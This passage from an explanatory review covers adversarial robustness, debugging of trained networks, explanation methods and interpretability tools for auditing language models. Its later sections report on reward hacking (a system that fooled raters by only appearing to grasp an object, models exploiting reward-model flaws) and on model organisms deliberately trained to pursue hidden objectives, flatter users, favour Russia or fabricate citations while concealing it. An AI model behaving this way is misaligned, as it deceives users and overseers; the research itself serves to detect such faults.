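Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the natural one. The function $\beta$ predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the natural test from its accuracy on the standard test. A model with $\rho=0$ does exactly as well on the natural test as $\beta$ predicts.

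Robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and most training methods meant to improve robustness had no effect on the natural tests. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped with several kinds of natural change. Even then, the best models gained only one or two percentage points on the newly collected photographs, and some models trained on 100 times more data gained nothing.

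Video was a partial exception. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame in each short stretch of video. Models trained to resist small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. However, this training also made the models less accurate overall. On the worst frames, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than networks of the same type without it on the first collection, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

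Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend tests with small pixel changes. They argue that nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing, so nobody can prove anything about a model on that basis. A second model could judge whether two pictures match, but an adversary might fool both models. A limit on the distance between two pictures is at least exact. They also cite findings that training against small changes improves resistance to some other changes, and describe how researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel changes.

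Gilmer and colleagues found little sign that robustness to small pixel changes generalises to other kinds of change. For natural photographs, the broadest evidence is the comparison by Taori and colleagues, although it covers only ImageNet classifiers from 2020 or earlier. High accuracy against pixel-limited attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model will cope with fog or a new hospital's scanner, though low accuracy is still a useful warning.

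### Is robustness to likely conditions enough?

A safe model may not need to withstand every possible adversary. Vandenburgh (2023) argues this in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, drawing on the philosophy of knowledge, where a belief is "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14 has a true belief but not a safe one, because the same clock would have misled them a minute later.

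Vandenburgh applies this idea to a Covid detector that partly relies on how much space an X-ray shows above the patient's shoulders. The detector may correctly diagnose a patient with Covid, but it could easily have given the same answer for a healthy patient who stood in the same position. An error could easily have happened if it occurs in a situation similar to the actual one, and pixel distance is a poor measure of that similarity. Standing a few centimetres to the left changes most of the pixels in a patient's X-ray but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical, although the situations behind them are very different.

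On this view, a model needs to be robust only to conditions that are likely where people use it. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may be acceptable where there is almost no SARS, but not in a hospital that regularly treats SARS. Adversarial examples matter only if someone is likely to submit them, and a hospital can prevent that by controlling access to its scanner and records. Vandenburgh makes an exception for systems whose inputs nobody can secure, such as software that looks for bots on social media.

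This argument is convincing for the hospital, but safety depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. Vandenburgh asks when a user may believe a model's answer, and for that purpose it makes sense to ignore remote possibilities. They do matter if one failure outweighs 100 million successes.

A short calculation shows how much the cost of a failure can matter. Suppose that a share $q$ of all inputs comes from attackers. Compared with an undefended model, a robust model's accuracy is lower by $\Delta c$ on ordinary inputs and higher by $\Delta r$ on attacked ones, and an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. The robust model is the better choice if:

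$$q>\frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c+k\,\Delta r}$$

An undefended model might have an accuracy of 76% on ordinary inputs and 0% on attacked ones, while a robust model has 70% and 40%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attackers submit more than 13% of the inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 0.15%. In a comparison of real models that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for one defence was 7.1% with all errors weighted equally. Goodfellow, a co-author, used this comparison to argue that researchers should estimate how often attackers will be present, because the true frequency is usually somewhere between never and always.

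The share $q$ is not fixed, though. Attackers go where attacks work, so a weak defence may attract more of them.

### When training seeks out the failures

Inputs that make a model fail can also become likely without an attacker. Many developers train a language model to produce answers that get high ratings from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate each answer. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training makes the language model more likely to produce them.

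This is the main concern of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023). The paper notes that reward models for language rate some gibberish highly, so developers have to add a penalty to keep the language model from drifting towards it. People are not reliable judges either. In one case, training produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object, and it fooled the people who rated it.

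Training can easily find rare failures that testing is likely to miss, because it tries many more answers. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one bad answer in 10,000. A tester who checks 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A training process that tries 30,000 random answers and reinforces whichever scores best has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real training is usually faster, because it builds on whatever has already scored well instead of trying answers at random.

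The FAR.AI authors rated how likely a main model is to exploit various kinds of helper. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| What the helper does | Main model's ability to exploit it | Main model's incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates the main model's answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people to judge answers that they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
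| Supplies behaviour for the main model to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audits the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

If a company keeps adjusting the training until a model passes an audit, it selects for models that pass, which may still have the fault. Companies may do this because they are reluctant to abandon an expensive model after one failed check. This weakens the apparent safety advantage of auditing, which is that the main model is not trained on the result.

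Developers have some protection because they can update a reward model during training, and people can correct its mistakes if they notice them in time and are not fooled themselves. FAR.AI was also much less worried about a well-intentioned main model that outsiders can trick than about a helper that fails, because a faulty helper can change what the main model learns to do.

Pressure towards inputs on which a model fails is the premise, of the four, that most strongly connects robustness with safety. It meets Vandenburgh's condition, since training makes those inputs likely, and it applies even where no outsider has access. But training can push the main model towards any text it is able to write, so a reward model needs a much broader kind of robustness than resistance to small changes.

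### Capability and the comparison with people

Mangal and colleagues doubt that better models will stop being vulnerable to adversarial examples. Such examples are, almost by design, unlike anything in a natural collection of data, so collecting more natural data may not cover them. They add that the largest models of the time still had adversarial examples. FAR.AI researchers point to a Go program that was stronger than any human player and still lost to an adversary. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a list posted on an online forum, mentions that people have persuaded language models to ignore their safeguards in ways that no automated search had found.

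Greater capability does improve robustness to some extent. Researchers at FAR.AI acknowledge that pre-training image classifiers on more data makes them more robust. They defined adversarial robustness as "solved" if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, their personal estimates were a 20% chance that it would be solved before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They therefore thought there was a 65% chance that the problem would eventually be solved.

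Making models robust has also tended to reduce their accuracy, which gives developers a reason to put it off. One leading defence cited by FAR.AI had an accuracy of 74% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 43% under small attacks, when the best undefended models reached 91% on ordinary photographs. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. If inputs with different correct labels are always at least $2\epsilon$ apart, then some function labels all of them correctly and withstands every change smaller than $\epsilon$. However, developers may not know how to train such a function.

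A common reason for not worrying about adversarial robustness is that people can be fooled too. Vandenburgh mentions convincing lies and mules painted to look like zebras. Researchers at FAR.AI mention cult members who have lost their possessions and sometimes their lives. According to Carlini and colleagues, people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have little time to look. Society still relies on human judgement, so it would be odd to demand that a model be impossible to fool.

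But people and models differ in how easily an adversary can exploit their mistakes. In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. Models do badly on all three counts. An adversary with a copy of a model can try a million inputs in private, then use one that works against every other copy. A con artist can't rehearse on copies of the victim, and a victim who notices the trick may not fall for it again. FAR.AI raises the possibility that people have the same kind of adversarial examples, which are just harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. Even if that is right, the difficulty of finding them gives people protection that models lack.

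### What the rest of the system can contain

Engineers also object to calling a model itself safe or unsafe. The textbook chapter *Safety* defines safety as the prevention of failures that cause death, injury, property damage, or harm to the environment or society. Software can cause these harms only by controlling a machine or influencing a person. On this view, robustness is a form of reliability because it reduces how often a component makes mistakes, but a reliable component can still be part of a dangerous system.

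The chapter illustrates the difference with a tank of flammable gas, an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and explodes more violently. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high makes the tank safer, even if the walls are thinner. Developers can protect a model in similar ways, such as with fixed limits on what it may do, an independent check on its answers, a way to undo its actions, or a person who can step in. The chapter warns that projects often discuss robustness at the expense of such measures.

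Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how later processing can catch a model's errors before they cause harm. Developers of a driving system, for example, can specify how many times in a row it may fail to recognise a pedestrian before the car does something unsafe. Suppose that the limit is five video frames and that the model misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is:

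$$0.01^5=10^{-10}$$

A mediocre model would then be part of a very safe system. But this requires the misses to be independent, which depends partly on robustness. If the pattern on someone's coat makes the model miss them, it may do so in every frame, and five misses in a row would then be almost certain. Such patterns can occur without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops sell shirts with road signs printed on them.

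An independent check that is itself a trained model adds little protection if whatever fools the main model also fools the check, or if training rewards the main model for getting past it. A mechanical speed limiter doesn't have these weaknesses. How much robustness a model needs therefore depends on whether the parts around it can fail for the same reason it does.

Robustness can also help within a larger safety design. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of machines that steer by camera, in which a more accurate vision model let engineers prove stronger guarantees about the whole machine. The vision models also tended to be more accurate on inputs where small changes did not affect their answers. A system could therefore check each answer for robustness and switch to a backup if the check fails. According to *Safety*, such checks often take as much computation as running the model several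 thousand times, which is too slow for most products.

### What laws and standards require

European law treats robustness and resistance to attack as related but separate duties. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may address with backup or fail-safe plans. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, and providers must take measures against them where appropriate, but the Act sets no minimum robust accuracy.

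Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

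The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 15 may therefore bind a particular provider later than the original dates.

In the United States, the main federal guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023, lists safety separately from security and resilience. It discusses adversarial examples under security, and robustness under validity and reliability. NIST's 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning classifies attacks and defences but sets no pass mark. Some regulators impose requirements on particular products. *Safety* reports that for new medical devices that use machine learning, the Food and Drug Administration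 asks for evidence of the model's reliability, a clinical trial of the whole product, and proof that the company followed accepted engineering practice.

Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are binding on a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to use mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers accidents caused by a system that is not good enough at its task, even though nothing has broken.

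Burton contrasts two ways of stating what such a vehicle system must do. The strict version is a contract that covers every input:

$$\forall i:\;A(i)\Rightarrow G\big(i,M(i)\big)$$

Whenever an input $i$ meets the assumptions $A$ about where and how people use the system, the output $M(i)$ must satisfy the guarantee $G$. One counterexample breaks the contract, as with any safety property. Burton considers it impossible in practice to prove this for all inputs, and turns to the kind of acceptance criterion that ISO 21448 proposes:

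$$P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)\ge AC$$

The system is acceptable if it meets the guarantee with probability at least $AC$. This is a claim about an average, so a single failure does not refute it. To check it, engineers need to know how often each kind of situation occurs, and Burton notes that nobody can know this exactly for automated driving.

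## Why people struggle to debug a trained model

To stop a failure from happening again, developers have to debug it, which involves four tasks: noticing the error, finding its cause, predicting where else that cause will produce errors, and correcting it without doing new damage. Someone who understands how a conventional program works can usually do all four. With a trained network, people can fail at any of them, depending on the fault.

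### A faulty program and a faulty network

Imagine a short program that screens patients for arthritis of the knee. For each patient, it receives the name of the hospital and the width of the gap between the bones, which a technician has measured on an X-ray:

```
if hospital == "Northside": return "arthritis"
if gap_in_mm < 3: return "arthritis"
return "healthy"
```

A programmer added the first line for a test and forgot to delete it. A doctor notices that the program has labelled a healthy Northside patient "arthritis". The programmer traces the steps for this patient and sees that the program stopped at the first line. She can tell from reading it that the line mislabels exactly those Northside patients who have a gap of 3 mm or more. Deleting the line corrects all of these cases and changes no other patient's label.

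Now suppose a neural network makes the same mistake. It receives the X-ray itself and has learned from labelled examples. Northside mostly treats severe cases and prints a tag in the corner of its X-rays, so the tag predicted arthritis well in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to check a model like this without knowing about the tag.

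She may not notice anything wrong. If the test X-rays come from the same hospitals, the tag predicts their labels too, and the model's accuracy looks excellent. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) calls such a model "right for the wrong reasons" and points out that common performance measures don't reveal the fault.

If a doctor does report a wrong label, the engineer still has to find the cause. The code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, so the error isn't in any line of it. The tag's influence is spread over many weights that also help produce the answers for patients without a tag. According to Kohli and colleagues, the usual debugging techniques are very hard to adapt to networks because networks are so large and have so little structure.

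Without knowing the cause, she can only guess where else the network will fail. It might be responding to the tag's lettering, to any bright patch in a corner, or to some peculiarity of Northside's scanner. Each guess explains the one wrong label but predicts different future errors. Correcting the fault is also risky, because changing the weights that respond to the tag may change the answers for other patients.

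People also lack a complete specification to check a trained model against. In the short program, "a gap under 3 mm" is the whole definition of arthritis, and the first line contradicts it. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for the pixels of an X-ray, so it isn't always clear whether a pattern that the network uses is a fault. A hospital tag has nothing to do with a patient's knee, but a faint texture in the bone could be an artefact of the scanner or an early sign of disease that doctors have overlooked. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding such cases takes expertise in the subject.

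### Patterns that people do not perceive

People can see a hospital tag once they know where to look. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks also rely on patterns that help tell objects apart but that people can't perceive.

They call any function that turns an input into a number a feature. One feature might measure how furry an image looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $\phi$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

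$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad\text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training favours any feature that improves accuracy, whether or not it is robust.

To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which most of the labels look wrong. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until the network chose that class, and relabeled the photograph to match. A picture that still clearly showed a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary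 photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one; for example, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only what people can see in those pictures would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%. On a selection of ImageNet photographs, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

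Whether an error based on non-robust features is a bug depends on the standard. The network was trained to be accurate on ordinary photographs, and non-robust features improved its accuracy, so by that standard using them was not a mistake. If the network is supposed to give the label a person would, the error is a bug, but no mistake in the code or the training procedure caused it. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "human" phenomenon, because people chose the notion of similarity that makes the errors look absurd.

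They also conclude that as long as a network relies on features that people can't perceive, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers may satisfy the reader but leave out what determined the answer. Making networks robust may be a way around this, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite studies suggesting that robust networks are easier for people to understand.

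Other researchers have disputed how much the experiment proves. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, shows that a network can learn to label test images correctly from unaltered pictures with wrong labels, provided that a trained model supplied those labels. Because the labels carry information about the old model, the new network may be copying that model as a whole, in which case its score is weaker evidence that the tiny alterations are useful in themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

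Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They got similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), but found that only some adversarial examples fit the theory. They compared each attacked network with four others that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If an alteration also affects the other four, it has probably changed a real pattern in the data. If it fools only the original network, it exploits a quirk of one training run, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

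When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful adversarial examples had almost no effect on the other networks. At a limit of 8/255, that share was only 0.2%. The quirks were also fragile. Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label 86% of the time for examples designed to fool only one network, compared with less than 5% for ordinary adversarial examples. Retraining from a new starting point would probably remove a particular quirk, though it might add others. It would not remove a dependence on real patterns, because the new network would find the same patterns in the same data.

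### Judging a model from its explanations

Many real faults involve things that people can see, such as tags and backgrounds, and developers have tools that are meant to expose these faults. The most common tool is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs with each model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

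One model was sound, another had learned to rely on the background, and a third had learned from wrong labels. The researchers also reset part of one network's weights to random values and tested another on breeds it had never encountered. The sound model got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the kind of heatmap, and the model with wrong labels got 1 or 2. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels, the reset network and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds mainly because of their wrong predictions, and rarely because of the heatmaps. That was sensible, because someone who can see that the breed is wrong doesn't need a heatmap to reject the model.

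Most participants said that the heatmaps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2 or 3 and some participants recommended the model, so they did not consistently act on what they saw. Other faults did not show up in the heatmaps. In a separate test without participants, heatmaps for wrongly labelled training pictures looked much the same as heatmaps for the same pictures with correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might behave differently with a subject they know less well than dogs, where they can't easily check the answers.

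In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the problem an engineer faces when nobody has mentioned a fault. About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine learning model. The faulty dog-breed model relied on a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The researchers told only one of two groups that such signals might be present. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, and some saw scores for how strongly the model depended on concepts the researchers had defined in advance. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

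| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but a rating in the middle of the scale would be unlikely to stop a company from selling the model. An engineer also can't use concept scores to test for a hospital tag if it has never occurred to her that one might matter.

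Some of the difficulty lay in the explanations. In tests on X-rays, heatmaps often highlighted a tag even when the model did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model depended on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur and looked for it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and concludes that some may be able to detect unknown spurious signals.

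Experiments like these can also make debugging look easier than it is if researchers show participants only the sentences that reveal a fault, because finding those sentences is a large part of debugging. Idahl and colleagues trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after removing every negative example that contained the word "movie". On test sentences with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. An explanation reveals this fault only if the sentence it explains contains "movie", and then the fault is easy to spot. Fewer than 3.3% of sentences contain the word, so someone who reads explanations for 20 random sentences has at least a 51% chance of never seeing the fault.

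### Watching a simple model make a mistake

Perhaps people would do better with a model simple enough to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw how the model worked, including the \$350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment in the test.

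The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by \$700,000, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a 726-square-foot apartment. Anyone who could see how the model worked had the information to catch this mistake.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But for the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings of either model stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. For a real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom, people who had no model estimated the price better than people who had one.

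The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the first two experiments, the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Knowing how the model worked made no significant difference among those who saw the message, but it again made the other participants worse at correcting the mistake.

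These participants were members of the public using a single linear model, and trained engineers might have noticed the bathrooms. Still, the model was about as easy to understand as a model can be. People failed because they didn't look closely enough at the apartment, so a clearer explanation of the model would not have helped.

### A fault that explanations helped people to find

Explanations do sometimes work. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested a common fault in which someone fills gaps in a dataset with the average value. In a dataset of adults' incomes, the researchers replaced the age of 10% of the people earning more than \$50,000 with the average age, 38. A model trained on this data may treat being 38 as a sign of a high income.

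Eighty online workers, 20 in each of four groups, had to decide whether a model's training data contained this fault. They answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. Each question showed plots for 1,000 people in the data. One group saw only the model's predictions. Two groups saw scores from SHAP or LIME, methods that estimate how much each input, such as age, contributed to a prediction. The last group saw explanations from a GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

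Participants were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 64.4% with the GAM, compared with 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with predictions alone. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for SHAP was ±11.5 percentage points, but SHAP and the GAM did better than the other two by a statistically significant margin.

This result is consistent with the dog-breed experiments because the task was different. Participants knew they were looking for one kind of fault and had practised recognising it. In an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, which inspired this one, 11 data scientists explored a dataset with similar tools but had to think of possible faults themselves. Only four mentioned the missing values. The plots probably helped too, because a strange cluster at age 38 is visible in a plot of 1,000 people but not in the explanation of one prediction.

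### Limits of explanations and limits of people

When people fail with an explanation, either it lacks the necessary information or they don't manage to use it. To tell which, Chen and colleagues trained computer programs to answer the same questions from the same information. If a program succeeds where people fail, the information was there, but if the program also fails, the explanation is probably at fault. The table compares the accuracy of people and programs on three questions. The human results for the first question come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

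| Question | Information | People | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| | No explanation | 70.7% | 82.3% |
| Will the prediction rise if one input value rises? | LIME | 69.4% | 94.5% |
| | SHAP | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| | No explanation | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| Do the training data contain the missing-values fault? | SHAP | 67.4% | 100% |
| | LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% |
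| | Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

For the first two questions, the programs in the table learned from just 16 examples, so they did not have the advantage of a huge training set. On the second question, SHAP helped neither people nor programs, which suggests a limit of the explanation. LIME gave the program nearly all the information it needed, but people's results varied widely, and only some learned to use it. On the third question, SHAP was the best explanation, but people using it still scored more than 30 percentage points below the program. No method was best for every question, so a developer who chooses one because it is popular may choose the wrong one for the task.

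Poor explanations can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 242 people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations of its decisions, some saw none, and some saw maps unrelated to the classifier, showing only what stood out in the picture. The people who saw the unrelated maps did worse than those who saw no explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the same kind of test with heatmaps that are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct about which part of the input drove the decision.

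These limits affect the four debugging tasks differently. People can easily notice a wrong answer when they know the right one, without any insight into the model. They struggle to notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons, because nothing looks wrong until someone suspects a particular pattern. When looking for a cause, people can test a suspicion about something visible, such as a tag or an average age. Existing explanations helped much less with causes that nobody had suspected, and better explanations alone may not be enough for patterns that people can't perceive. Tools that read a network's activations might reveal more than heatmaps do, but someone still has to interpret the results.

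Understanding a model helped most with predicting further errors, at least when the model was simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had looked at their model's workings, seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the apartment with three bathrooms accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. The same information that distracted their participants, who were pricing one apartment after another, helped the researchers, who were looking for a weakness.

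To correct a network, someone has to judge what it should ignore and then change its weights, and people are much better at the first task. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) therefore leaves only the judgement to people. It deals with networks that base their answers on a set of visual concepts. Computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious, and the method removes such concepts and retrains the model. A person has to recognise that the background is irrelevant to a bird's species, but doesn't have to know which weights to change.

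## Whether tools that read a model's internals help to find its errors

Some tools examine a network more deeply than heatmaps do and turn its activations into words. Developers use them to check new models before release. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether auditors with such a tool find more errors than auditors who can only chat with the model.

### Planting an error and counting who finds it

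Testing whether these tools help requires a model with a known error. Natural errors are rarely suitable because their causes are usually uncertain, so researchers plant one. They train a working language model to behave oddly, for example by flattering every user. The result is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. An auditor who doesn't know what the researchers planted then investigates the model and tries to name the behaviour. The researchers repeat this with different tools and count the successes. A tool helps only if auditors using it succeed more often than auditors who can only chat with the model.

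The auditors may be teams of people, but people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench*. Most recent experiments therefore use AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps. Researchers can run an agent on the same model as often as they like.

### What the tools take in and return

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers, for every word or part of a word. A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation $h$ and rewrites it as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

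$$h\approx b+a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots+a_md_m$$

The constant $b$ and the entries $d_1,\dots,d_m$, called features, are fixed once the autoencoder is trained. For any activation, nearly all the strengths $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are zero. The tool returns the few active features, each with a label, such as "criticism of government regulation", that a person or another model has written after looking at texts where the feature is strong. A concept that was missing from the autoencoder's training text may have no feature.

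An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Given an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", it answers in plain English. It is more flexible than a dictionary, but the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%.

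Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, needs no question. One copy of the model writes a short description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model.

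Gradient attribution takes in an input and two possible answers, and returns a score for each part of the input. If $\Delta(x)$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the score for part $i$ is:

$$g_i=\frac{\partial\Delta(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient $g_i$ is how quickly the model's preference for "yes" changes when part $i$ changes slightly. For the linear bird classifier described earlier, it is the weight on each pixel value, 0.01 or −0.01. Many heatmaps are made with this calculation. Gradient attribution estimates what the answer depends on, whereas the other three tools describe what an activation contains.

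### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to investigate it. They first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper that supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases without revealing that it was doing so. A user would notice only unrelated oddities. The teams had to find the objective behind them, which was to do whatever reward models supposedly overrate.

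Three of the four teams succeeded. Sparse autoencoders were among their techniques, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this early work depended crucially on access to the model's training data. When Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The tool may therefore have served mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating text.

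Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with agents that had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, agents with the new tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. Agents with the new tool still missed the motive in at least 85% of audits. The tool mainly helped them connect the individual oddities they had found, and did little to help them find more.

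The researchers also had an advantage that ordinary auditors lack. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might have picked the wrong layer.

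More information did not always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group apparently expected the problem to come from the later stages and looked mostly there.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models, because testing tools on only one can't establish which work in general. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations about AI safety, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and uniformly positive feedback for anyone who works at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

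The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

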